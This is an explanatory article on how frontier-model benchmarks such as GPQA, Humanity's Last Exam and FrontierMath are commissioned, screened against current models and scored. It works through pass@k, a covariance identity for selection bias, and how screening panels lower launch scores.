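# How benchmark problem sets are constructed and selected to measure frontier model capability

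## What a problem set measures and where selection enters

An artificial intelligence benchmark is a collection of problems with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers give each problem to a model, mark its response, and report the share of problems it solved. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and governments and outside researchers read them as evidence of what frontier models, the most capable systems, can do. Most frontier models are large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to answer written questions in writing.

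A problem set is the fixed collection of problems used to score models. Each problem usually comes with an answer key, the reference answer that a person or program uses to mark the response, though programming problems tend to have a set of tests instead. A score therefore depends on the model, the problems and the marking rule. The same model gets a different score on a different set of problems, and the size of the difference depends on how the problems were chosen.

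### From broad exams to open problems

The best-known problem sets form a rough succession. MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Its makers wanted a broad test because models had caught up with people on the narrower language tests then in use. GPQA (2023) contains graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that skilled people from other fields mostly failed even with a search engine. It was made partly so that researchers could study how to supervise a model that knows more than its supervisors. Phan, Gatti and colleagues made *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) because leading models had passed 90% on MMLU, too near the top for the exam to separate them, a state called saturation. The set holds 2,500 expert questions in dozens of subjects, and its makers rejected any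 candidate question that the models of the day answered correctly. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of several hundred problems by mathematicians, from undergraduate to research level. These problems are unpublished because a solution on the web can end up in a model's training data (contamination), and a correct answer may then show only memory. All these sets have answer keys, so they can test a model only on what some person has already worked out. Epoch AI has since removed that limit by adding open problems, which are research questions with no known solution.

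The succession orders problems by how hard people find them, but the order can be different for models. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), estimated the difficulty of each question in GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, from the answers of 22 models. These estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty that the question writers had assigned. People and models may struggle with different things, or the writers' labels may have been a poor guide even to what people find hard. In either case, "graduate-level" describes where a question came from better than it predicts which models will get it wrong.

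### Problem set, candidate pool and target population

A claim about capability usually covers more problems than the set contains. Someone who takes a high GPQA score to mean "this model can do graduate chemistry" has in mind all the chemistry questions a graduate student might face, most of which nobody has written down. Those questions are the claim's target population. Builders select the problem set from a candidate pool, which is all the problems that contributors submitted or the builders considered before anyone removed any. The pool is itself a selection from the target population.

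NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Even when the two estimates are the same percentage, the estimate of generalized accuracy has a wider confidence interval, because it has to account for how the score would vary with a different choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

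That wider interval accounts for chance in a random draw of items, but few benchmark builders draw items at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and treated the items in each as a sample from a much larger conceptual set. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling even in part, and 7.0% used it exclusively. Another 12.3% took their items solely from readily available datasets. The paper gives the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. The competition's questions use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a score on them would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models have had trouble. An error bar computed from the AIME questions alone would not reveal this problem.

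### Attempts, harnesses and pass@k

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Results also depend on the harness, which is the code, tools and budget the evaluator uses to run the model. A model that can run programs and check its own work has a different chance of success than the same model answering in one go. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a test of an agent, meaning a model that acts over many steps through tools, as a test of "the harness and the model working together."

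The standard measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. A problem that a model solves 17% of the time on a single attempt has a pass@10 of about 84%.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and it greatly overestimates success when applied to a set's average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. They print three of the problems, on which a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Putting the average, about 36%, into the formula with k = 10 gives 99%. Applying the formula to each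 problem separately gives almost 100%, 84% and 5%, which average to 63%. The result is lower because ten attempts rarely solve the hardest problem. On the full set, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred, whereas the formula applied to the average would have predicted practically all of them.

To estimate pass@k without this error, Chen and colleagues ran n attempts on each problem (200 in their case), counted the number c that passed the tests, and computed

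1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. Averaging the result over the problems gives the score for the set.

Repeated attempts help less when failures cluster on particular problems. NIST reports that a set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two groups of tasks: word problems about small tables, and judgments of whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent from one attempt to the next, and their scores varied more between questions. Extra attempts would therefore probably raise the score more on the logic questions, despite the similar starting scores.

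A stricter convention counts a problem as solved only if every attempt succeeds. In its post, Anthropic calls this pass^k and gives the example of a 75% success rate per attempt, which makes the chance of succeeding in all three of three attempts about 42%. The same model's chance of solving the same problem at least once in three attempts is about 98%, so a score is hard to interpret without its counting rule.

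### The covariance identity

Selection enters a benchmark result when people choose which problems to include, which attempts to count towards the score, and which results to publish. The same algebra applies to all three choices, and it is easiest to see in the choice of problems.

Take a candidate pool and one model. For each problem let Y be 1 if the model solves it and 0 if it does not, and let S be 1 if the builders keep the problem and 0 if they remove it. The score on the pool is the average of Y, written E(Y). The score on the kept problems is the number both kept and solved divided by the number kept, or E(SY) / P(S), where P(S) is the share of the pool that the builders keep. Subtracting one from the other gives

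score on kept problems − score on pool = [E(SY) − P(S) E(Y)] / P(S) = Cov(S, Y) / P(S)

The covariance Cov(S, Y) is the share of the pool that is both kept and solved, minus what that share would be if keeping and solving were independent. It is negative when solved problems are less likely to be kept than unsolved ones.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 candidate problems and a model solves 600 of them. The builders keep 400, of which the model solves 150.

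| | Solved | Not solved | Total | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 150 | 250 | 400 | 37.5% |
| Removed | 450 | 150 | 600 | 75.0% |
| Whole pool | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 60.0% |

The share of problems both kept and solved is 0.15. If keeping and solving were independent, it would be 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the covariance is −0.09. Dividing by 0.4, the share kept, gives −0.225, which is the fall of 22.5 percentage points from 60% to 37.5%. The model did not change, and 37.5% is its correct score on the kept problems. That score misleads only a reader who takes it for the score on the pool.

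In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, the statistician Meng (2018) built a theory of non-random samples around this identity and described it as a trivial variation on an older result about ratio estimators. It holds exactly for any sample, however chosen, because the right-hand side is a rearrangement of the left. Meng's one condition is that the recorded values can be trusted. For a benchmark, this means the marks must be correct, and sometimes they are not. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

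Now let each unit be one attempt instead of one problem, with S marking the attempts that count. Chen and colleagues also tested a version of Codex with further training on correct, self-contained functions. It solved 37.7% of HumanEval with a single attempt per problem. When they generated a hundred attempts per problem and kept the one whose words the model had assigned the highest average probability, the score was 44.5%. Keeping an attempt that passed the tests, whenever there was one, raised the score to 77.5%. That last rule keeps one attempt in a hundred, so P(S) is 0.01, and with so small a share kept, a covariance of only about 0.004 between being kept and passing is enough to produce the gain of 40 percentage points.

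For publication, the units are results, and S marks those that somebody makes public. A developer who lists only solved problems shows a success rate of 100%, regardless of the results on the rest. Selection can shift a score in different directions at the three points. Removing problems that models solve lowers the score, while counting the best of many attempts raises it, and a single published figure can contain both effects.

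A larger problem set does not fix this. Meng rewrites the gap as the product of three terms: the correlation between S and Y, the square root of (1 − f)/f, where f is the share kept, and the standard deviation of Y. In the example these are −0.375, 1.22 and 0.49. The number of problems affects the gap only through f, so if the builders keep 4,000 problems from a pool of 10,000 in the same way, the gap is still 22.5 points, with a smaller standard error. Meng applied this to polling for the 2016 US presidential election, where the estimated correlation between supporting Donald Trump and being recorded in the data as a supporter was about −0.005. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people are about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400.

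### Levels and rankings

Comparing two models only partly corrects for selection, because the difference between their scores stays the same only if selection lowers both equally. Suppose a second model solves 550 of the 1,000 candidates, including 160 of the 400 kept. It scores 40% on the problem set, 2.5 points ahead of the first model, but trails by 5 points on the pool. In general, when whole problems are removed from a set, the difference on the pool is the average of the differences on the kept and the removed problems, weighted by their shares of the pool (Li, 2026, *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*). Here that is 0.4 × (−2.5) + 0.6 × 10 = 5 points in favour of the first model.

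Li derives a break-even value from this by dividing the lead on the kept problems by the share of the pool removed. If the lead is 2.5 points and 60% of the pool was removed, the order reverses when the gap between the models shifts against the leader by more than about 4.2 points from the kept problems to the removed ones. Readers can compute this threshold from published figures if the builders report how much they removed, but they need scores on the removed problems to tell whether the shift is that large.

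Li's measurements suggest that large exclusions are common and that reversals in the order of models are much less common. In an audit of ten widely reused benchmarks, from fields such as recommendation and document retrieval, seven excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the units they evaluate. Li could restore the missing part of one, a test of predicting links in a network of word meanings, and compared 15 pairs of models on it. One pair changed order, on only one of the two metrics. For coding, Li compared two subsets of SWE-bench, a set of real software faults for models to repair, with the larger sets they were drawn from. Among 276 pairs of systems, four changed order on the first subset and two on the second, which is within the range that random subsets of the same size produce. The first subset was selected by a rule about scope and the second by human reviewers. Neither selection used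 the answers of the models being compared, and a filter that does use them can be expected to change the order more.

All these calculations require the model's performance on the problems the builders left out. Researchers can measure this within a candidate pool by running the model on the rejected problems, if the builders kept them. They can't measure it for the part of the target population outside the pool, because nobody wrote those questions. The identity still applies there, with S marking the problems that reached the pool, but there is no data from which to estimate the covariance. The only evidence about its sign and size comes from how the builders assembled the pool: whom they asked for problems, what they asked for, and what they paid for.

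## Commissioning graduate-level and expert questions

David Rein and colleagues built GPQA by paying specialists to write questions and then other people to try to answer them. Humanity's Last Exam collected questions through an open call with cash prizes, and Epoch AI commissioned FrontierMath from professional mathematicians. All three groups wanted very hard questions with answers that a program can mark. Their collections are quite different because they recruited different people, rewarded different things and judged question quality differently.

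### GPQA and its Diamond subset

GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". A question is Google-proof if a capable person from another field can't work out the answer with a search engine, and Rein and colleagues tested this directly. A specialist in biology, physics or chemistry wrote a question with four answer options. A second specialist in the same field answered it and gave comments, and the writer could then revise it once. A third specialist answered the revised version. Three skilled people from other fields also tried it, with full access to the web.

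The experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. Writing a question took about 30 minutes, each of the two expert validators spent about 15 minutes on it, and each of the three non-experts spent about 20. That makes about two hours, or $200, per question, and about $120,000 for the whole set. Half of the time went to testing whether non-experts would fail. They could earn large bonuses for correct answers, since a failure shows that a question is hard only if the person was trying.

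Across all the questions collected, non-experts averaged 34% after spending more than half an hour per question with web access, compared with 25% for blind guessing. Expert validators averaged 65%, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they later acknowledged. Rein and colleagues put 448 questions into the main version of GPQA. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the stricter rule for the 198 questions in the Diamond subset, which required both expert validators to answer correctly and most non-experts to answer incorrectly. Rein and colleagues also accepted questions that one expert answered correctly and the other got wrong through an obvious mistake.

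Diamond is the hardest part of GPQA only for people outside a question's field, such as a physicist answering a chemistry question, though people often omit that qualification. It includes only questions that both expert validators answered correctly. Some of the questions this rule excludes had wrong answer keys, and others probably depended on something that only the writer knew.

Three non-experts are also a small sample. If each has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, at least two of the three will still fail about 35% of the time, and the question will count as Google-proof. If all three are guessing among four options, two or more will be right about 16% of the time, and a properly difficult question will be excluded. Diamond therefore contains some questions that non-experts can answer fairly often, and another three non-experts would probably do slightly better on it than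 the original three did.

For the same reason, the validators' results on Diamond are a poor human baseline. The makers used those results to choose the questions, which raises the expert figure and lowers the non-expert one. The 65% and 34% come from the larger collection, although *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, gives them as human scores on Diamond's 198 questions. The top model on the page, GPT-6 Astra, scores 96.3%. Setting that beside 65% compares a model on the selected questions with people on the larger collection. A fair comparison needs scores on Diamond from experts who had no part in selecting its questions.

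### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI collected the questions for Humanity's Last Exam through a competition, which they describe in the *Nature* article *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries supplied the questions, and most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers judged the questions and awarded $5,000 for each of the 50 best and $500 for each of the next 500, from a prize pool of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, which may have motivated some academics more than a $500 prize.

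The prize pool comes to $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions, about the same as GPQA's cost per question. But GPQA's $200 also covered five attempts to answer each question, while the prizes paid only for writing questions and went to at most 550 of them.

An open call leaves the mix of subjects largely to whoever responds. Mathematics supplies 41% of the questions, biology and medicine 11%, computer science and AI 10%, physics 9%, chemistry 7% and engineering 4%. The humanities and social sciences together account for 9%, and other subjects for the remaining 9%. The emphasis on mathematics was partly deliberate, because the organisers wanted to test deep reasoning. Because of this weighting, a model that improves by ten percentage points in mathematics and nowhere else gains 4.1 points on the whole exam, while the same improvement in the humanities and social sciences adds 0.9.

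Contributors had to send a short answer, a detailed solution, and their name and institution. The question had to be original, or at least a non-trivial synthesis of published information, and it could draw on the contributor's unpublished research. The organisers ruled out open-ended questions, matters of opinion and anything about weapons of mass destruction. Of the final questions, 24% are multiple choice with five or more options, and the other 76% are exact-match questions, where the model has to produce the answer itself.

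The rules also banned questions that a web search would answer. GPQA had checked for this with people, while Humanity's Last Exam used models after its release. If a model got a question right with a search tool and wrong without one, a person examined the question, and the organisers removed it if the answer was easy to find. Removing these questions left model scores about the same.

Contributors held back questions that current models could answer, leaving about 13,000 for human reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields. In the first round, one to three reviewers scored each question against a rubric and suggested improvements to its author. This left about 6,000 candidates. In the second round, organisers and reviewers approved the final questions from those rated good or outstanding. The approved questions make up the public set of 2,500 and a private set.

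The reviewers' instructions for Humanity's Last Exam, which Phan and colleagues reproduce, allow three to five minutes per question. That is too short to solve a typical question, but reviewers judged whether it followed the guidelines and did not have to verify the whole solution. GPQA's expert validators had to answer each question themselves, which takes longer and catches different faults. Most of the search for wrong answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam happened through later audits and reports from the public.

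The quicker review let in questions that GPQA's Diamond rule would have excluded. The organisers wanted knowledge from contributors' own experiments, which is hard to confirm from the literature. A second specialist may well not know the answer to such a question, which would disqualify it under that rule.

### FrontierMath

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, describe a collaboration with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, writers of questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Fields Medal winners. Each problem had to be new and unpublished. Its answer had to be an integer or another definite object, such as a matrix or symbolic expression, so that a program could compare it with the known solution. Other mathematicians then reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty.

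According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a model now submits its answer as a short Python function that must return the result within 30 seconds. The answer can therefore be a number too long to write out conveniently. The model can also run Python programs while working on the problem, so problem writers have to assume that it will try brute force.

Question writers also have to make the problem hard to guess. For FrontierMath, Besiroglu and colleagues set the limit at a 1% chance of finding the answer without doing the mathematics, and reviewers looked for shortcuts. If every author kept to that limit, guessing should yield fewer than three correct answers on average across the 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3. On GPQA Diamond, random guessing would get about 50 of the 198 questions right. On Humanity's Last Exam, random guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone could add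 up to 4.8 percentage points to the total score (24% of the questions, times a chance of at most one in five). GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the whole exam, partly because the organisers had used its failures to choose the questions.

It is not certain that all FrontierMath problems resist guessing. One contributor, commenting on the essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, wrote that the problems "vary greatly in guessability". The contributor had treated resistance to guessing as a strict requirement, but another mathematician had said that he had not fully taken in that requirement.

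FrontierMath problems come in four tiers of difficulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* says that Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones that would suit an advanced graduate student, and calls only Tier 4 "research-level". Elsewhere, Epoch AI has called Tier 3 roughly research level, so a claim about "research-level mathematics" may cover both Tiers 3 and 4 or only Tier 4.

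The proportions have also changed. In November 2024, Tiers 1, 2 and 3 made up 25%, 50% and 25% of the base set, and by February 2025 they made up 20%, 40% and 40%. A model that solved 60% of Tier 1, 30% of Tier 2 and 10% of Tier 3 would score 32.5% with the earlier proportions and 28% with the later ones, which is one reason to report each tier separately.

For Tier 4, Epoch AI offered mathematicians $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini, an OpenAI model released in 2025, could not solve. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that participants signed nondisclosure agreements and discussed the work only on the messaging app Signal, in case emails ended up in training data. In May 2025, thirty of them spent a weekend in Berkeley, California, working in groups of six to finish the set.

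In its invitation to the meeting, Epoch AI asked each participant to bring a problem that tests mastery of a technique from their own research. Colleagues in nearby fields would help make it harder for current models, and judges would then assess it. The judges also gave an award for the best problem, taking into account its originality, its depth and how long they expected AI to be unable to solve it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the original Tier 4 had 50 problems, some of which could take experts weeks to solve. Corrections have since reduced it to 43.

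These incentives favour problems that are close to someone's specialism and happen to be hard for models. A typical week of mathematical research also includes many routine steps, which the $7,500 payments did not reward.

### Difficulty judged by authors and measured on people

Mathematicians sometimes misjudge how difficult a problem will be for a model. At the Berkeley meeting, Ken Ono, a number theorist and one of the meeting's leaders, gave o4-mini what he considered a good PhD-level problem, and the model solved it in about ten minutes. FrontierMath's tiers rest on difficulty ratings by authors and reviewers. Difficulty for other people should be easier to predict than difficulty for models, but until 2025 nobody had compared these ratings with the results of people who had not written the problems.

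Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* uses a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to compare people with o4-mini. About forty strong undergraduates and subject experts, in eight teams, had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems. They could use the internet but not generative AI. The teams averaged 19%, and o4-mini solved five problems, or 22%. The human score rises to 35% if a problem counts as solved when any of the eight teams solved it, which is similar to pass@8 for a model.

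Research-level problems (Tier 3) made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of the full benchmark, so Epoch AI calculated a score for each tier and weighted the scores to match the full benchmark. This raised the teams' average to about 30% and their combined score to 52%. It also put o4-mini at about 37%, nearly twice the 19% the model had scored when Epoch AI ran it on the full benchmark. This was the only case where anyone could check the adjustment.

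The organisers probably chose the easier problems to be accessible to good undergraduates, which would make the competition's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems easier than most problems in those tiers. Tiers are evidently too broad to use for adjusting a result from 23 problems to about 300. The human figures of 30% and 52% come from the same adjustment and are just as doubtful. The teams also lacked some of the expertise needed for the advanced problems, and they might have solved more with more time.

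GPQA has the better evidence about human performance because five people attempted each question. Collecting this evidence becomes very expensive as problems get harder. At $100 an hour, a twenty-minute attempt costs about $33, while a problem that takes an expert a week would cost $4,000 per attempt, and many attempts would fail.

| | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
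| Who wrote the questions | Paid specialists in three sciences | Nearly 1,000 contributors to an open call | Mathematicians working with Epoch AI |
| Money | Almost $100 an hour on average | Prizes for up to 550 questions | In Tier 4, $7,500 for a problem that o4-mini failed |
| Form of the answer | One of four options | 76% exact-match, 24% multiple choice | A number or other object that a program can check |
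| Chance of a lucky guess | 25% | At most 20% on multiple choice | Below 1% by design |
| Human review | Two experts and three non-experts attempt the question | Reviewers score it against a rubric, then organisers approve it | Mathematicians check correctness, clarity and difficulty |
| Main evidence of difficulty | Non-experts fail and experts succeed | Current models fail | Authors' and reviewers' ratings, plus o4-mini's failures in Tier 4 |

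### What a short answer leaves out

Marking answers by comparing them with a key limits what authors can ask. For example, a student would normally be asked to prove that infinitely many prime numbers leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. But a proof can take many forms, so somebody has to read it or translate it into a formal language that a computer can check. An author who needs a short answer could instead ask how many such primes there are below 1,000. The answer is 87, but anyone who can write a few lines of code can find it without knowing why there are infinitely many. FrontierMath needed problems whose numerical answers can't be calculated without using the theory.

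*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, written by a former Olympiad medallist in early 2025, argues that problems with numerical answers tend to rely on familiar ideas and careful calculation. The medallist had helped choose problems for competitions with numerical answers and found it surprisingly difficult to come up with creative ones. At the time, OpenAI reported that its o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath with a Python tool. The medallist found the same model somewhat worse at Hungarian high-school problems, many of which call for proofs, than they had been in ninth grade.

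The two results are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI let the model reason for much longer than the public version allowed. The public version scored 11% in Epoch AI's own test. Some of the gap between the benchmark and the school problems may therefore come from the harness. The point about writing creative problems with numerical answers does not depend on the model, and the writer reports hearing the same from other competition setters.

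Humanity's Last Exam required its reviewers to give a score of zero to requests such as "Give a proof of..." or "Explain why...", and to questions about ethics. Models do write out an explanation when they take the exam, but it doesn't affect the mark. Another model, o3-mini, extracts the final answer and is instructed to consider only whether it matches the key.

In subjects where experts disagree about interpretation, question writers have to choose an interpretation in advance. One published sample question gives a verse from the Hebrew Bible and requires the model to identify all the syllables that end in a consonant. Scholars reconstruct the ancient pronunciation in different ways, so the question names four scholars whose research the model must follow. This gives the question a definite answer, but it then tests whether the model knows and can apply one school's findings, not whether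 it can judge between rival reconstructions as a linguist would. GPQA's selection rule has a similar effect, since a question on which two experts reasonably differ can't get into Diamond.

These formats also leave out most of research. Nobody can write an answer key in advance for deciding which question is worth asking, designing a way to answer it or noticing that the original idea was mistaken. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* states that a high score would not by itself suggest that a model can do research autonomously. The exclusions don't necessarily bias scores in one particular direction. For example, a set without proofs would understate the mathematical ability of a model that is better at proofs than at long calculations.

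### One question under three sets of rules

Another sample question from Humanity's Last Exam concerns a small oval bone on each side of a hummingbird's tail. The bone sits in a sheet of tendon where one of the tail muscles attaches. The required answer is the number of paired tendons the bone supports.

The question suits the exam's rules well. Its topic is narrow enough to need a specialist in bird anatomy, and most of its text specifies exactly which bone is meant. A program can mark the answer immediately. The answer is searchable if some anatomical description gives the number in a form that a search engine can find, but a reviewer with five minutes could check that only roughly.

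FrontierMath's reviewers would reject a question of this type even if it were about mathematics, because the answer is probably a small whole number. If only the numbers from one to six are plausible, a guess has about a one-in-six chance of being right, nearly as high as on a five-option multiple-choice question, even though this question counts as exact-match.

For GPQA, the writer of a question about hummingbird tail tendons would have to add three wrong options, and two other biologists would have to choose the right one. Few biologists know these tendons. If one of the two chose wrongly because they had never studied them, the question would probably not reach the Diamond subset, even if its answer key were correct and all three non-experts answered wrongly.

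The instructions for Humanity's Last Exam would require a reviewer to give a zero to a question about why hummingbirds have this bone and what it does in flight, although an anatomist might find that question more interesting. A good answer would draw on comparisons with related birds and on the mechanics of the tail, and would include an assessment of how strong the evidence is.

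## Screening candidate questions against current models

Humanity's Last Exam sent a question to reviewers only after several language models had answered it incorrectly, as they did the hummingbird question. This rule is a model screen, which keeps or drops a candidate question depending on whether current models solve it. The models used for this test are the screen's panel. A screen spares reviewers many easy questions, but it also lowers scores at launch, by different amounts for different models.

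### The rules in use

Phan and colleagues tested every submission on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. They also tested text-only questions on o1-mini and o1-preview. An exact-match question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. More than 70,000 logged attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review. These counts don't show what share of questions the models could answer, because one question may account for several attempts. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the question's author to change it, for instance by altering the number of answer choices.

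Other screens keep questions that some models answer correctly. For *MMLU-Pro*, a harder version of MMLU, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran eight small open models on the original questions and dropped the 5,886 that more than four models answered correctly, about 42% of the total. Four of the models were from Meta's Llama 2 line, in two sizes, with or without extra training for conversation. The others were Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and two versions of Yi-6B. The researchers then added questions from other sources, raised the number of answer options from four to as many as ten, and had experts review the result. The finished set has 12,032 questions.

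BigCodeBench-Hard consists of 148 of the 1,140 programming tasks in BigCodeBench. Its makers kept tasks that fewer than half of the models on the benchmark's leaderboard solved. Hugging Face's *Announcing BigCodeBench-Hard, and More* gives two more conditions, which don't depend on any model's answers. A task had to need more than two software libraries, and its reference solution had to be longer than the average of 426 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process).

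OpenAI screened its science benchmark, FrontierScience, against its own models. The public part has 100 short-answer questions at the level of the international science Olympiads and 60 research problems, which a grading model marks out of ten against a rubric. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the writers had to change an Olympiad question if one of "various internal models" answered it correctly, and that they discarded or heavily rewrote a research problem if a model scored highly on it. The paper says the evaluation is expected to be "biased against these models relative to others". OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), says it is expected to be "somewhat biased". Neither document names the internal models or says how many questions the screen affected, so readers can't tell how large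 any bias is.

### How a screen sets the launch score

*ARCH-B* (2026), which introduces a set of architecture questions for models that read images, generated 2,200 candidates automatically and tested them on Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pixtral Large and GPT-4.1. It sent human reviewers the 1,013 questions that at most two of the four models had answered correctly. None of the models had solved 147 of these, one had solved 256, and two had solved 610, which works out to an average score of 36% across the four models.

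Three or four of the models answered each of the other 1,187 candidates correctly, so the panel averaged between 75% and 100% on those questions and between 57% and 71% on all 2,200. The screen alone lowered the average by at least 20 points. Under this rule, the panel's average on the surviving questions can't exceed 50%, however good the models are. MMLU-Pro's rule has the same ceiling for the original MMLU questions, and the ceiling is zero for exact-match questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

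These ceilings apply to the answers the panel gave during screening. The score of a model outside the panel depends on how much its correct answers overlap with the panel's. Suppose models A and B each solve 600 of 1,000 candidates, and 450 of those are the same questions. If the builders drop every question that A solves, 400 remain. A scores 0% on these, while B solves 150 of them and scores 37.5%, although both models solved 60% of the original pool.

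More generally, if A solves a share a of the pool, B solves a share b, and both solve a share j, then

B's score on the kept questions = (b − j) / (1 − a)

Suppose models A and B each solve 600 of 1,000 candidate questions, and the screen removes every question A solves. If B's successes were independent of A's, the two models would have 360 solved questions in common, and B would still score 60% on the remaining 400. If they had 550 in common, B would score 12.5%. A screen can therefore lower the scores of models that weren't used in it, especially those that solve many of the same questions as the screening model.

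The launch scores for Humanity's Last Exam fit this pattern. The four models on the panel that can read images scored 2.7% (GPT-4o), 4.1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 4.6% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 8.0% (o1). Grok 2 was not on the panel but scored only 3.0%, which suggests a large overlap between the questions it could answer and those the panel could. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, also not on the panel, scored 6.6%, less than o1. Two newer models did better on the questions without images, DeepSeek-R1 with 8.5% and o3-mini with 13.4%. They may have been more capable, or they may have benefited from not being used in the screening, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. Phan and colleagues state that the low scores are "partially by design".

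### Questions that survive by chance

The models on the screening panel scored above zero because a model can fail a question once and solve it the next time. Phan and colleagues chose to keep such questions. How much these questions affect the scores depends on how many failures the screen requires.

If a model solves half the questions in a pool with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, its average score is 50%. The builders run it once and keep every question it fails, which is a fifth of the easier half and four fifths of the harder half. The easier questions now make up 20% of the set, so the same model's expected score on a second run is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. Anyone who used the 0% from the first run as a baseline would report a gain of 32 percentage points, even though the model had not changed.

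Requiring more failed attempts helps. The figures below assume that attempts are independent, whether the builders run one model several times or several equally able models once each.

| Failures required | Share of the pool kept | Easier questions in the kept set | Expected score on a new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 32% |
| 2 | 34% | 6% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 26% | 1.5% | 21% |

The score approaches 20%, the model's real success rate on the harder half. Humanity's Last Exam required four or six failures on an exact-match question, which helps explain why the models on its panel later scored in single digits. Part of those scores may come from the exception for multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of the exam. If one model in six had answered each of them correctly during screening, the panel would have averaged 4% before any effect of chance. Phan and colleagues warn that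 small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

Letting writers resubmit a question weakens the screen. If a model solves a question 80% of the time and the writer can submit it five times, the chance of at least one failure is 67%. Rewards for questions that a model fails, like Epoch AI's payments for Tier 4 problems, encourage writers to keep trying, so benchmark builders would do well to rerun the model on the final version of each question.

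A more thorough method is to estimate how often each model succeeds. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, ran nine models 40 times on each item in tests of behaviour such as following instructions with constraints. They kept an item if at least one model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time. With this many runs, a single unlucky one has almost no influence on which items are kept. But the method takes 360 runs per item instead of nine, which is practical for short answers and much less so for problems that take a model hours.

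### What a model loses by its own vote

In the example of models A and B, the panel member lost all its points because it was the only voter. Each voter has less influence on a larger panel, and Li calculated the effect that remains.

Suppose a panel of four models keeps a question when fewer than half of them solve it, meaning at most one. The fourth model's answer matters only when exactly one of the other three solved the question, because the panel keeps the question regardless if none did and removes it regardless if two or three did. When the fourth model's answer does matter, the question stays if that model fails it and is removed if it succeeds. So a model's answer can only add questions it failed and remove questions it solved, and neither can raise its score.

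Li proves this for any panel, threshold and pool by comparing two sets, one chosen with the model on the panel and the other with an outside model in its seat. Let h be the number of questions in the first set, e the number found only in the first and l the number found only in the second. The model failed all e and solved all l. If its score on the second set is s, then

score with the outsider voting − score with its own vote = [e × s + l × (1 − s)] / h

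No term on the right-hand side can be negative. If h is 100, e is 4, l is 6 and s is 50%, voting lowers the model's score by five points. The proof requires that the same answers be used for voting and scoring.

To measure this penalty, Li used stored results from many models on BigCodeBench and MMLU. For each panel size, Li drew 100 panels at random and applied the published rules. Swapping a panel model for an outside model changes the questions for other reasons too, so Li subtracted the change in the first model's score when the same outside model replaced a different panel model.

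On BigCodeBench, a model in an eight-model panel lost 4.07 points (95% interval 3.71 to 4.37), and a model in a 96-model panel lost 0.39. On MMLU, the loss was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64. The loss was close to inversely proportional to panel size on BigCodeBench and fell more slowly on MMLU as the panel grew.

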